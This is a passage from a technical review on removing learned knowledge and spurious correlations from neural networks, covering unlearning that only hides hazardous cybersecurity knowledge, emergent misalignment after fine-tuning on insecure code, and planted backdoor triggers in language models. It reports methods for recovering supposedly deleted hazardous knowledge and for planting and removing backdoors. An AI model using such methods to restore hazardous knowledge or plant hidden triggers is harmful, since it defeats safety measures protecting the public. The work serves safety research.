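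The recovery rate somewhat overstates how much the unlearned model remembers, because guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy. If the original model scored 60%, a model that knew nothing would have a recovery rate of 42%. But a recovery rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of about 53%, far higher than guessing would give.

Deeb and Roger also checked the test on a case where they knew the information was still there. They taught a model invented birthdays by training only the lower half of its layers, until it reached 98% accuracy. Then they froze those layers and ran unlearning on the upper half alone. Accuracy fell to 35% on the birthdays chosen for deletion and was 82% on the others. Since the lower layers hadn't changed, they still held the birthdays, and retraining quickly brought accuracy on the deleted ones back to 83%.

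A low recovery rate is weaker evidence that knowledge is gone than a high rate is that it remains. If unlearning hid each fact in a separate part of the model, retraining on some facts might not expose the others. The test also needs many independent items, so Deeb and Roger say it doesn't suit a general ability such as programming. A single spurious correlation is hard to test for the same reason.

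In one of their tests, however, gradient difference and training on wrong answers came close to removing the facts completely. The facts were invented birthdays that the model had learned in fine-tuning, after its original training. Both methods had recovery rates below 35%, and a model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31.2% after the same retraining. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning makes shallower changes, which are easier to reverse, but they tried only one such dataset.

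### Right answers that still rank first

The relearning test shows that knowledge has survived, but not how unlearning hid it. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap studied how it was hidden, using neurons as interpretable units, in public models that other researchers had trained to forget the cybersecurity part of WMDP. They concluded that most of the methods appeared to hide the hazardous knowledge without removing it.

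According to 新智元, the benchmark has 1,987 questions, and some unlearned models scored close to 25% on the usual test, in which a model chooses A, B, C or D. Shone and Dunlap also removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still ranked first on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

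Random guessing would put the right answer first a quarter of the time, and a model without the specific knowledge might do better by ruling out implausible options, but "most" is still well above a quarter. The other nine models may not have lost the knowledge either, because a method that scrambles how a model processes all text about computer security will lower the probability of the right answer even if the weights still hold it.

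Some methods did work in roughly this way. Text about cybersecurity acted as a trigger that disrupted the model's calculations, and 新智元 reports that the methods that looked most successful on the usual test were of this type. Other methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, left the calculations mostly unchanged. The answer seemed to form partway through the layers, and the model suppressed it shortly before the output. Neurons that are active for all kinds of text had become 3 to 50 times as active, and in one method hundreds of times as active.

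Unlearning had left the facts in place and added something compact that blocked them, which was much easier to locate than the facts themselves. In several models, returning a few dozen neurons to their earlier state made some of the right answers rank first again. With two methods, unlearning had shifted the activations for cybersecurity questions in one common direction. When Shone and Dunlap removed that shift, the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%.

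Questioning alone can also recover supposedly deleted knowledge. In a November 2026 study, researchers at Microsoft Research and the University of Massachusetts Amherst retrieved target facts in 72.8% to 84.3% of attempts after unlearning by fine-tuning, compared with 87.5% without unlearning (reported by 何, 2026, in *AI 遺忘機制破功 微軟研究揭對抗提示洩漏率逾七成*).

### Whether the training objective causes the hiding

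These failures could mean that learned associations can't be cut out, but they would also occur if the knowledge were easy to remove and the training objectives didn't target its removal. The loss functions for gradient ascent, NPO and RMU measure the model's outputs or activations on certain texts. None of them has a term for information left in the weights, so a model whose weights still contain a perfectly hidden fact can have as low a loss as one whose weights no longer contain it. Gradient descent starts from the trained weights and moves in small steps, so it will probably hide a fact long before removing it.

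RMU is the clearest case. Its loss on the forget set is lowest when the activations equal a fixed random vector, and the easiest way for the model to do this is to detect the topic and add noise. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal research note, found that RMU mostly does this, and that removing the noise largely restored the model's coherence on hazardous topics.

Sondej and Yang saw similar effects when they compared loss functions. Training a model to give the target word a low score was extremely effective at stopping it from producing the answer, but the model still selected that answer in a multiple-choice question. Another loss penalized cosine similarity between old and new activations. A model can lower this similarity by adding a large random vector to the original activations, and their model's activations grew this way. Replacing cosine similarity with an inner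 product caused much less damage for the same amount of forgetting.

Experiments by Deeb and Roger count against entanglement as the main reason that unlearning methods hide knowledge instead of removing it. If facts were so entangled with a model's other abilities that removing them would badly damage the model, the retain term, which protects those abilities, would prevent the removal. Deeb and Roger tried weakening this term and leaving it out. Even when unlearning with RMU was so strong that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, retraining recovered most of the deleted historical dates.

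Storage still seems to play a part, because the same objective had different results on different knowledge:

| Method | Recovery of facts from original training | Recovery of facts from extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | at least 88% | below 35% |
| Training on wrong answers | at least 88% | below 35% |
| RMU | at least 88% | high |

Gradient difference and training on wrong answers could remove facts the model had learned recently but not facts from its original training. Each method used the same loss function in both cases, so the difference must come from the facts, perhaps because original training had tied the older ones to more of the network. The objective matters as well, since RMU failed to remove even the recently learned facts (last column).

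The updates for Paris and Madrid overlap, which is further evidence that storage matters, since any method that ignores the overlap will disturb one fact while deleting the other. Yet CIR reduced this problem on the same model, with the same stored facts, by changing how it computed the update. So the poor record of unlearning is good evidence that removal doesn't happen by default, but much weaker evidence that it is impossible.

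### Checks for a claim of removal

Deeb and Roger's definition carries over to spurious correlations. Suppose that the colored patches in the skin-lesion data had appeared beside malignant lesions instead of benign ones. If an edit has truly removed the correlation, the edited weights should not reveal which of the two happened. In practice, an engineer can train a comparison network on balanced data, which never had the correlation, and see whether the edited network behaves differently from it in any of these tests:

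1. **New forms of the question.** An edit may only cover the kind of input used to make it. For the skin-lesion classifier, the test pictures should include patches of other sizes and positions, and real patches as well as pasted ones. The engineer should compare the probability of "malignant" with and without the patch, because a patch can shift the probability a long way without changing the label.

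2. **Further training on unrelated data.** This is the cheapest way to find a shallow erasure. If ordinary training on pictures without patches brings the reliance back, the edit only suppressed it.

3. **Relearning.** The test for facts doesn't transfer directly, because training on biased pictures teaches the correlation afresh. But the engineer can count how many biased pictures the edited network needs before it relies on the patch again, and give the comparison network the same training. If the edited network gets there much sooner, some of the correlation was probably left. Deeb and Roger object that relearning speed has no reliable baseline for facts in language models. For a small image classifier, the comparison network provides one.

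4. **Partial reversal of the edit.** The engineer can restore a few of the changed weights, or remove a common shift in the activations. If a small reversal is enough to bring back the old behavior, the edit added a block and left the correlation underneath.

5. **The nearest abilities.** Average accuracy would have hidden most of what Merullo and colleagues found about arithmetic and rare facts. The skin-lesion classifier needs separate tests on whatever most resembles the patch, such as lesions with strong colors or sharp edges, and on rare kinds of cancer.

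## Removing correlations picked up in fine-tuning

Most developers who need a specialized language model fine-tune an existing one, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. A correlation that the model picks up at this stage should be easier to remove than an older one. If the developer still has the original model, comparing its weights with the new ones shows exactly what changed. Deeb and Roger's relearning tests also offer some support, since two unlearning methods came close to removing facts learned in fine-tuning but failed on facts from the original training.

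### A persona that came with the code

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The models learned to write insecure code, but also began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answers unrelated to code. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow task makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated ones. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The rate depends heavily on the questions. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, but only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

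Gilligan-Lee and colleagues explain this as a spurious correlation. By their account, the code came from GPT-4o, with instructions to hide the vulnerabilities as a malicious programmer would. Every training example therefore combined a task (writing insecure code) with a persona (someone who means harm). The model's answer y to a prompt x can be split up by the personas p that it might adopt:

P(y | x) = Σₚ P(y | x, p) · P(p | x)

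Suppose a malicious persona gives harmful answers 60% of the time, and other personas never do. If the model adopts the malicious persona on 0.1% of prompts, 0.06% of its answers are harmful. If fine-tuning raises the persona's share to 30% on every kind of prompt, 18% of the model's answers are harmful.

The spurious feature here is part of the answers the model learns to give, rather than part of the input as in Waterbirds. No training example breaks the correlation, whereas some Waterbirds training images do.

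The main evidence for this explanation is a control experiment. When Betley and colleagues framed the same insecure code as material for a security course, the misalignment largely disappeared. The task hadn't changed, so the apparent intent behind it must have made the difference.

Nadaf couldn't reproduce this contrast in the answers of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. After training on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. The expected difference appeared only in the gradients, where the first training step on insecure code pushed the model toward misaligned answers about 7% harder, on average, than the first step on the educational version.

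### Whether a single direction carries the persona

If the persona lies along one direction in the activations, it should be easy to remove. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Soligo and colleagues in which removing a single direction neutralized the misaligned behavior across models fine-tuned in different ways.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) looked for such directions with a sparse autoencoder. The researchers compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on incorrect advice and picked, out of 2.1 million features, the 1,000 whose activity had risen most. They then steered the model with each feature by adding a multiple of its direction to the activations. Ten features stood out because adding any of them made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.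 The strongest represented what the researchers call a toxic persona.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models, related to sarcasm, deception, manipulation and attempts to defeat safeguards. Steering with a single feature made aligned models misaligned at rates of up to 62% and brought misaligned models almost back to normal.

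So one direction can control the persona, but this doesn't prove that the persona is stored only there. Wang and Veitch's experiments on truthfulness showed that edits at many places in a network can each control a behavior. Nadaf tested the point more directly, using persona directions taken from the model before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf found these directions by having the model read the same text twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once as cautious, and comparing the activations.

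Adding these directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. But projecting them out of a misaligned model while it was answering removed only 36% of the misalignment. The experiment doesn't show whether the rest arises through other mechanisms or whether this method is too weak to remove the persona fully.

### Low-rank fine-tuning and GRASP

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues look for the persona in the weights instead. Their method relies on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes each weight matrix W and trains only a small addition to it:

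W′ = W + ΔW, where ΔW = BA

If W has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, it contains about 26 million weights. With a rank of 32, B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, so LoRA trains only about 328,000 numbers, or 1.25% as many. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, splits the change into a sum:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term detects one pattern, v, in the matrix's input and writes another, u, to its output. The patterns all have length 1. Each term's singular value, σ, gives its strength, and the terms are ordered from strongest to weakest.

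The method, GRASP (gradient projection of associated spurious patterns), assumes that the first term is the persona. It works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA in the ordinary way, so that it picks up the persona.
2. For each matrix that LoRA changed, compute u₁ and v₁, the top singular vectors of ΔW. Keep these and discard the fine-tuned weights.
3. Start again from the original model. At every training step, remove the part of each matrix's gradient g that lies along u₁v₁ᵀ:

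g ← g − (u₁ᵀgv₁)u₁v₁ᵀ

Of the three possible targets of removal, GRASP therefore aims at the link that training creates. Take a matrix with only four weights, and let u₁ and v₁ both be (1, 0):

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Gradient | 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Gradient after GRASP | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 |

The original weight of 5 stays in place, so the model can still use that connection as it did before fine-tuning. Projecting the direction u₁ out of the matrix's output would instead delete the whole top row, including the 5 and the 2. But GRASP leaves the 0.5 in the gradient, so the model could still learn to produce the persona's output pattern in response to a different input pattern.

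The projection is also only approximate, because the usual training algorithm, AdamW, rescales the gradients afterward. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues checked how much this mattered in a small model. The component along u₁v₁ᵀ averaged 0.718 of the total size of the weight change in ordinary fine-tuning and 0.015 with GRASP.

### When the largest change is the spurious one

This calculation does not show that the first term is spurious, but Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove under three assumptions that it is close to the persona. They treat the gradient from training example i as the sum of a persona part, pᵢ, and a task part, tᵢ.

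1. The persona is coherent. It has the same form in every example and varies only in strength, so pᵢ = αᵢuvᵀ, where u and v are the persona's true output and input patterns. Let α be the average strength.
2. The task is complex. Its gradient is tᵢ = μ + ξᵢ, where μ is the average and ξᵢ is noise with a typical size of at most τ. The average is spread about evenly over r separate patterns. Writing insecure code, for example, covers database attacks, memory errors and passwords left in the code.
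3. The correlation is surprising. The persona's pull α is much larger than both ‖μ‖, the size of the average task gradient, and τ/√N, where N is the number of examples. The argument for this is that the original model can already write code, so the task requires only moderate changes. But it has no reason to expect malice behind every piece of code, and safety training has suppressed such personas.

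The top singular vectors then satisfy

|u₁ᵀu| · |v₁ᵀv| ≥ 1 − 2‖μ‖/(α√r) − O(τ/(α√N))

The left side is 1 if both patterns match the persona's exactly, and 0 if either is at right angles to the persona's. The last term shrinks as the dataset grows, but the middle one doesn't. Suppose the task has 16 patterns. If α is five times ‖μ‖, the middle term is 2/(5 × 4) = 0.1, so with enough data the match is at least 0.9. If α is half of ‖μ‖, the middle term is 2/(0.5 × 4) = 1, and the bound allows a match of zero.

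The bound is therefore vacuous when the model already expects the correlation. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues see this as a strength, since the theorem gives no guarantee where the method shouldn't apply. But the algorithm would still subtract the largest term, which might be part of the task. They suggest first inspecting the singular vectors and judging whether they represent something worth removing, so GRASP still requires judgment even though it doesn't need labels.

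Many ordinary correlations in fine-tuning data are probably already present in the pretraining data. ImageNet, for example, contains many pictures of ducks on water, so a network pretrained on it would likely associate waterbirds with water before being fine-tuned on Waterbirds.

In two of the experiments, one term dominated. In a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, the first term accounted for an average of 60.2% of the variance of ΔW across the matrices and was 2.3 times as strong as the second. In a model fine-tuned on political material, it accounted for 63.4% and was 2.8 times as strong. This fits the theory, but a dominant term could also reflect the topic or format of the data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on a narrow domain generally leaves strong biases in the activations, which can reveal the domain.

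### GRASP compared with concept ablation

Seeing what happens when GRASP removes the term is the better test. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues compared GRASP with concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025. During fine-tuning, CAFT projects the unwanted direction out of the activations, so the model can't use that direction even where the original model used it legitimately. One version finds candidate directions with principal component analysis (PCA), which picks out the directions of greatest variation, and another takes them from a sparse autoencoder.

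The first experiment fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter coding model on insecure code. The task score is the share of 1,000 new coding prompts on which the model wrote vulnerable code, as it was trained to do. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Method | Misaligned answers | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, about 2 epochs | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT with PCA | 0.5% | 84.8% |
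| CAFT with a sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0% | 92.3% |

After three epochs, GRASP kept 98% of the task score and removed all the misalignment the test could detect. Because the original model already wrote vulnerable code on 39.9% of the prompts, this amounts to 97% of the improvement from fine-tuning. After two epochs, GRASP had kept only 86% of the improvement, and its task score was slightly above that of CAFT with PCA but still below that of CAFT with a sparse autoencoder. GRASP therefore needed the third epoch only to outscore CAFT with a sparse autoencoder.

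The misalignment rates come from 100 answers to each of eight questions, with incoherent answers excluded. A rate of 0.5% is about four answers, so GRASP's lead over the better version of CAFT is small. With incoherent answers included, ordinary fine-tuning produced 59.1% misaligned answers and GRASP still produced none.

In the second experiment, they fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on subtly wrong medical advice. GRASP cut the share of misaligned answers to general questions from 2.7% to 0.5%, or from about 22 answers to four. The model's medical advice matched the intended kind as closely as it did after ordinary fine-tuning, scoring 2.28 out of 5 both times. A version of CAFT that used directions found by GRASP left more misalignment (1.3%) but scored higher on the medical task (2.85).

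Projecting the direction out only at inference reduced misalignment further, to 0.3%, but it also made the model refuse to answer 65 of the 800 general questions and lowered its score on the medical task to 1.18.

The third experiment used text written by people. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned another 1.5-billion-parameter model on 3,407 Reddit posts about personal finance, 70% of them right-leaning and the rest neutral. They then asked it about unrelated political topics, such as immigration and gun control:

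| Model | Right-leaning score | Quality of financial advice (0–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.336 | 1.69 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.473 | 0.77 |
| GRASP | 0.397 | 0.99 |

GRASP more than halved the political drift, from 0.137 to 0.061. With GRASP, the model also gave better financial advice than with ordinary fine-tuning, but worse than before any fine-tuning. The experiment shows that GRASP can reduce a bias, but gives little evidence about whether it preserves a useful skill, because the training hadn't taught the model one.

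### When the task is part of the persona

Activation removal can stop a model from learning its fine-tuning task, as Nadaf's version did. Projecting the persona directions out of the activations throughout fine-tuning lowered misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, while projecting out random directions had almost no effect. But the model learned none of the bad advice in its training data. A model fine-tuned on harmless data under the same projection learned its task fully.

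Nadaf points out that giving reckless medical advice may be one way of being a reckless character. The task and the spurious feature would then overlap in meaning, even if a network stored them separately.

Results from a simpler remedy, stopping fine-tuning early, support this. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) finds that it usually avoids emergent misalignment while keeping more than 90% of the task performance. It worked when models were fine-tuned on insecure code, but with bad medical advice, misalignment appeared early and couldn't be separated from learning the task.

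The result for code is somewhat at odds with GRASP's third assumption. If the persona had a much stronger pull than the task, the model would probably learn the persona first, although a change in the weights may take time to affect its answers.

Nadaf also tried a projection on the gradients, as in GRASP, but misalignment was 26.6% with it and 26.7% without. This doesn't refute GRASP, which takes its directions from the weight change itself. Nadaf took them from the original model's activations, and they accounted for only 0.3% of the weight change in models that other researchers had made misaligned.

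In a closer comparison, Nadaf also blocked eight directions derived from the weight changes of three misaligned models. The misalignment rate fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%. The reason for the weaker result is unclear because the model, training data and set of directions all differed from those in the GRASP experiments.

### Other routes to the same behavior

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tried to prevent emergent misalignment with a penalty. They identified 20 sparse autoencoder features in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that could both cause and reverse misalignment. During fine-tuning, they compared each feature's activation zₖ with its activation zₖ⁰ in the original model, and added a penalty if it moved in the harmful direction. For features that rise with misalignment, the loss is

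L = L_task + λ Σₖ max(0, zₖ − zₖ⁰)²

and for those that fall, the two activations trade places.

Without the penalty, 40% of answers were misaligned after fine-tuning on bad financial advice. The strongest penalty reduced this to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers became incoherent. Features chosen using the financial advice data also worked for other kinds of harmful training data. Averaged over six datasets, a weaker penalty cut misalignment by 93% and lowered performance on the intended tasks by only about 4%.

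These results come from a single epoch. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued training, the misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. Freezing all the layers after the penalized one didn't prevent this. But the misalignment disappeared when they replaced the penalized layer's activations with the original model's during generation. The misaligned behavior therefore depended on that layer, apparently through directions that the penalty didn't cover.

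A new search of the same layer found more features that could control misalignment, and penalizing both sets kept the misalignment rate lower. This supports the claim that the behavior is distributed, or at least that a network can readily distribute it when training rewards doing so. Removing the features that currently produce the behavior may not be enough if the data still reward it.

The same thing happened to a variant of GRASP that used labeled examples to find the persona's direction. Its share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6% after one epoch to 3.3% after two. GRASP itself stayed at zero for three epochs, which is encouraging, but three epochs may be too short a test.

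### Cutting a finished model

GRASP needs the original model, the fine-tuning data and a second round of training, so someone who has only the finished model can't use it. An engineer who has both models but no data could subtract ΔW, but that would remove the new skill along with the persona.

Nadaf tried three ways to edit the persona out of finished weights, and all failed. In the most revealing attempt, Nadaf projected the persona directions out of the matrices that write to the model's hidden state. Adding the persona to the activations then brought back misaligned tendencies at the same small dose as before the edit. When Nadaf extracted the persona directions again from the edited model, about 97% of them lay in the space that the edit was meant to clear. Nadaf didn't try editing finished models along the directions derived from the weight changes, so these failures don't rule out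 that approach.

More training can work better. Wang and colleagues found that training on 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. But Nadaf cites a 2026 study by Dubiński and colleagues in which misalignment still appeared in particular contexts after common remedies, so a low rate on ordinary questions doesn't prove that it is gone.

Part of the difficulty may be that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. Shone and Dunlap found this reuse by comparing individual neurons in fine-tuned models with the same neurons in the original models, across several kinds of trained behavior, including emergent misalignment.

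Vetter and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text related to the persona features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful acts. Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, which gives a model only a score for each answer. They suggest that such a sparse signal could have this effect because it activates a representation the model already has.

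If so, a neuron that helps produce misaligned answers after fine-tuning may also help the model understand a villain in a novel, and removing it would damage both. This supports the argument's premise that detectors for a spurious feature also serve other purposes. But it also means that fine-tuning adds little more than a new link to an existing ability, and the original weights show what that link replaced. This view supports GRASP's choice of target.

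### Removing planted correlations

A backdoor is a spurious correlation that someone plants deliberately. The attacker adds training examples in which a trigger phrase always precedes some behavior, and the model learns to show that behavior whenever the phrase appears. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) tested whether removing a known backdoor would also weaken others.

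The experiments used six language models with between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and eight backdoors, each triggered by three unusual words. Two backdoors switched the output to French or German, two made it positive or negative, two changed it to capitals or lowercase, and two produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB". To remove one backdoor, the researchers trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary text in which 1% of the samples contained its trigger, followed by a normal continuation. This taught the model to ignore the trigger.

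In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, as did removing either of the backdoors that changed the case. Training on the same kind of text without triggers had no such effect, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the result. The fixed-sentence backdoors, however, kept working almost every time after other kinds of backdoor were removed, though removing the fixed-sentence ones weakened some of the others.

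Bouger and colleagues suggest that removal carries over when two backdoors require similar changes to the model. For each attention head and MLP ℓ, they measured the average distance d(ℓ) that its activations moved during a removal, and then compared two removals, i and j:

distance = Σ_ℓ |dᵢ(ℓ) − dⱼ(ℓ)|

They report that removal can carry over when this distance is small. But the distance measures only how far each component's activations moved, not in which direction, so two quite different changes could look the same.

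Alternatively, the training may have taught the model to ignore strange three-word phrases in general. That can't be the whole explanation, because the fixed-sentence backdoors had the same kind of trigger and survived the training.

Bouger and colleagues propose using the overlap as a defense. Developers would plant their own backdoors and then remove them, hoping to weaken any that an attacker had hidden. Entanglement would help here, because the developers want the removal to spread. An attacker could respond by choosing behaviors like the fixed sentences, and a backdoor planted in another way might not overlap with the developers' at all.

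## Training so that the correlation is absent or kept in a known place

A developer who can't cut a correlation out of a finished model can train again, as GRASP does for fine-tuning. The new run can leave out the examples that teach the correlation, use settings that discourage it, or confine unwanted knowledge to parameters that the developer later deletes. Another option is to train a fresh model to copy one that has already gone through unlearning. These options differ in cost and in what the developer has to know:

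| Option | Knowledge required | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Remove some training examples | For a weak correlation, nothing about the feature; for a strong one, which examples have it | A new training run, plus a short one to score the examples |
| Raise the learning rate | Nothing about the feature | Training runs to find a good rate |
| Reserve parameters for the unwanted knowledge | Labels for at least some of the unwanted examples | A new training run with about 5% more computation |
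| Unlearn, then copy into a fresh or damaged network | A small labeled set | In small tests, 60–80% of a new training run for the strongest protection |

### How few examples teach a correlation

Leaving out the examples behind a correlation is hard because a network needs so few of them. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a fixed pattern, such as a small square or noise across the whole picture, to a few training images from one class. They then counted the test images x for which adding the pattern raised the predicted probability f of that class by more than a threshold:

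f(x with pattern) − f(x) > ε

With ten classes, ε was 0.1. For the strongest noise pattern, the share of such images rose significantly when only three training images contained the pattern, on three standard datasets with at least 50,000 training images each. Accuracy fell significantly on images with the pattern but hardly changed on ordinary test images, so the usual test would not have revealed the problem.

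Penalizing large weights and adding random noise to the inputs during training both weakened the correlation. Filtering looks less promising, since a filter that catches 99% of 1,000 biased images still leaves ten. But the pattern in these experiments was identical in every image, which probably makes it easier to learn than a natural background.

### Removing the hardest examples

It also matters which images contain the spurious feature. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, scored the difficulty of each training image by how wrong a network was about it early in training:

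difficulty = ‖p − y‖

Here p is the list of probabilities the network gives to the classes, and y has a 1 for the right class and a 0 for each of the others. Suppose there are three classes and the first is right. If p is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the difficulty is 0.37, and if p is (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), it is 1.07. The score comes from *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021), an earlier paper on shrinking datasets.

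Mulchandani and Kim drew a line through 100 CIFAR-10 training images, 2% of one class. When they chose the easiest images in the class, the trained network almost never mistook images of another class for this one because of a line. When they chose the hardest, the network mislabeled nearly every test image from the other class that had a line.

With the easy images, the network relied on the line at first and later stopped. A likely reason is that the core features of an easy image soon bring its loss close to zero, so the image then adds little gradient toward using the line. The loss on a hard image stays high for longer, and using the line lowers it quickly.

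They found the same pattern in celebrity photographs. In a training set for telling men from women, 10% of the men wore glasses and none of the women did, so the network often misclassified women with glasses. Removing the hardest tenth of the photographs with glasses, about 1% of the training set, improved accuracy on these women considerably. Removing the easiest 97% of the photographs with glasses didn't help at all.

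That test used labels for glasses. Mulchandani and Kim avoid the need for these labels by removing the same share of the hardest images from every class. This works when the spurious feature is too weak to make images noticeably easier, because images with the feature then occur at every level of difficulty, and the hardest images removed include the ones with the feature that matter most. The method reduced reliance on glasses and made a network less likely to mistake dog sleds for skis, two classes that often share snow and trees in the background.

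But hard images can be valuable. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* cut a training set in half and found that leaving out the hardest examples did not improve accuracy. The paper suggests that with enough data, keeping them can only help. In the skin-lesion data, the hardest images might include rare cancers.

When the correlation is strong, removing the hardest images from the training set can make a network rely on it more. In Waterbirds, the background makes most images easy to classify, and the hardest tend to be the exceptions, in which the background doesn't match the type of bird. Only about 5% of the waterbirds in the training set are on land, so removing the hardest 5% of waterbirds could leave almost none with a mismatched background.

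For strong correlations, Mulchandani and Kim use labels for the spurious feature and remove only hard images that follow the correlation. With this method, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.8% to 90.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 92.5%. Part of the gain may come from balancing, since they also made the two classes equal in size. Last-layer retraining did about as well with similar labels and much less training. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) points out that such labels are typically unknown.

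The method is therefore most useful for weak correlations that nobody has identified. But a developer who doesn't know the feature may not know whether the correlation is weak, and removing the hardest images does harm when it is strong.

### Larger learning rates

Changing the learning rate doesn't require labels. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, trained networks on pictures of two handwritten digits. The left digit determined the label, and a brighter digit on the right matched that label in 97.5% of the training images. Networks trained with larger learning rates relied more on the left digit and did better when the right digit no longer predicted the label. Results were similar across many datasets and architectures.

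Barsbey and colleagues found that confident mistakes on the exceptions play an important part. A rough calculation shows how they could. Suppose there are 1,000 training images, 25 of them exceptions, and the network gives the shortcut's answer a probability of q. With the usual loss, each image that fits the shortcut pulls the network toward it with a strength of 1 − q, and each exception pulls against it with a strength of q:

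| q | Total pull toward the shortcut | Total pull against it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.5 | 22.5 |
| 97.5% | 24.4 | 24.4 |
| 99.9% | 1.0 | 25.0 |

Small steps would bring the network close to the balance at 97.5% and leave it there. A large step can overshoot that balance, and then nearly all the gradient comes from the exceptions. The network can lower the loss on these exceptions by weakening the shortcut or by learning the core feature.

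On this account, a large learning rate would do little if the training data contained no exceptions, as in the biographies where every nurse was a woman. Even when it helps, it reduces reliance on the spurious correlation but doesn't guarantee that the reliance disappears. Barsbey and colleagues also found that networks trained this way kept more of their accuracy when whole neurons were deleted, so the learning rate affects how a network stores useful information as well as which features it uses.

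### Reserving parameters for unwanted knowledge

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) limits which parameters each training example can change. The network calculates its answer as usual, but the training program multiplies the gradients by a mask that depends on the example. A mask value of 1 lets an update through and 0 blocks it, so the developer decides where the network can store what it learns from each example.

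Researchers trained one language model so that the updates for the word "California" went to a single coordinate of the hidden state. After training, that coordinate was also associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although the researchers had not routed those words. They call this effect absorption. Training on labeled examples builds a useful detector in the chosen place, and the network then uses it for related unlabeled examples. This lowers the loss on those examples, so gradient descent is less likely to build another detector elsewhere.

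Absorption lets the method work when some labels are missing, but it can capture knowledge that the developer wants to keep. For example, deleting the California coordinate would presumably affect what the model can output about Oregon.

In a larger test, on a model with 700 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues sent updates for 20 words and word pieces related to virology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers, then deleted those neurons. The deletion did a lot of damage, raising the loss by 1.69 on text about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary text. They repaired the model with 32 training steps on ordinary text, then retrained it briefly on two of the hazardous texts. After that, the loss was still 0.18 higher on hazardous biology and 0.03 higher on ordinary text.

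Selective gradient masking, from Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, prepares the model for the deletion during training. The developer reserves a few attention heads and MLP neurons in each layer, and the training program handles each text according to its label:

| Training text | Reserved parameters during the calculation | Parameters that the text can change |
|---|---|---|
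| Labeled unwanted | Active | Only the reserved ones |
| Labeled wanted | Set to zero | Only the others |
| Unlabeled | Active | All |

The rest of the model learns to work without the reserved parameters by training on the texts labeled "wanted". After training, the developer permanently sets those parameters to zero.

Shilov and colleagues used this method to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. They compared the result with models trained without the biology articles, and with models trained without the medicine, chemistry and environment articles as well. At any given level of performance on other subjects, masking left the model worse at biology than either filter did. Filtering by article misses the biology in articles about other subjects,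 and absorption can capture some of it.

One experiment measured the effect of missing labels directly by training a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. The experiment left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After the deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. A filter would have removed only the labeled Spanish, so the model would have learned from all 144 million unlabeled tokens. Leakage under masking fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. If every label is correct, however, filtering leaks nothing, and masking can at best match it.

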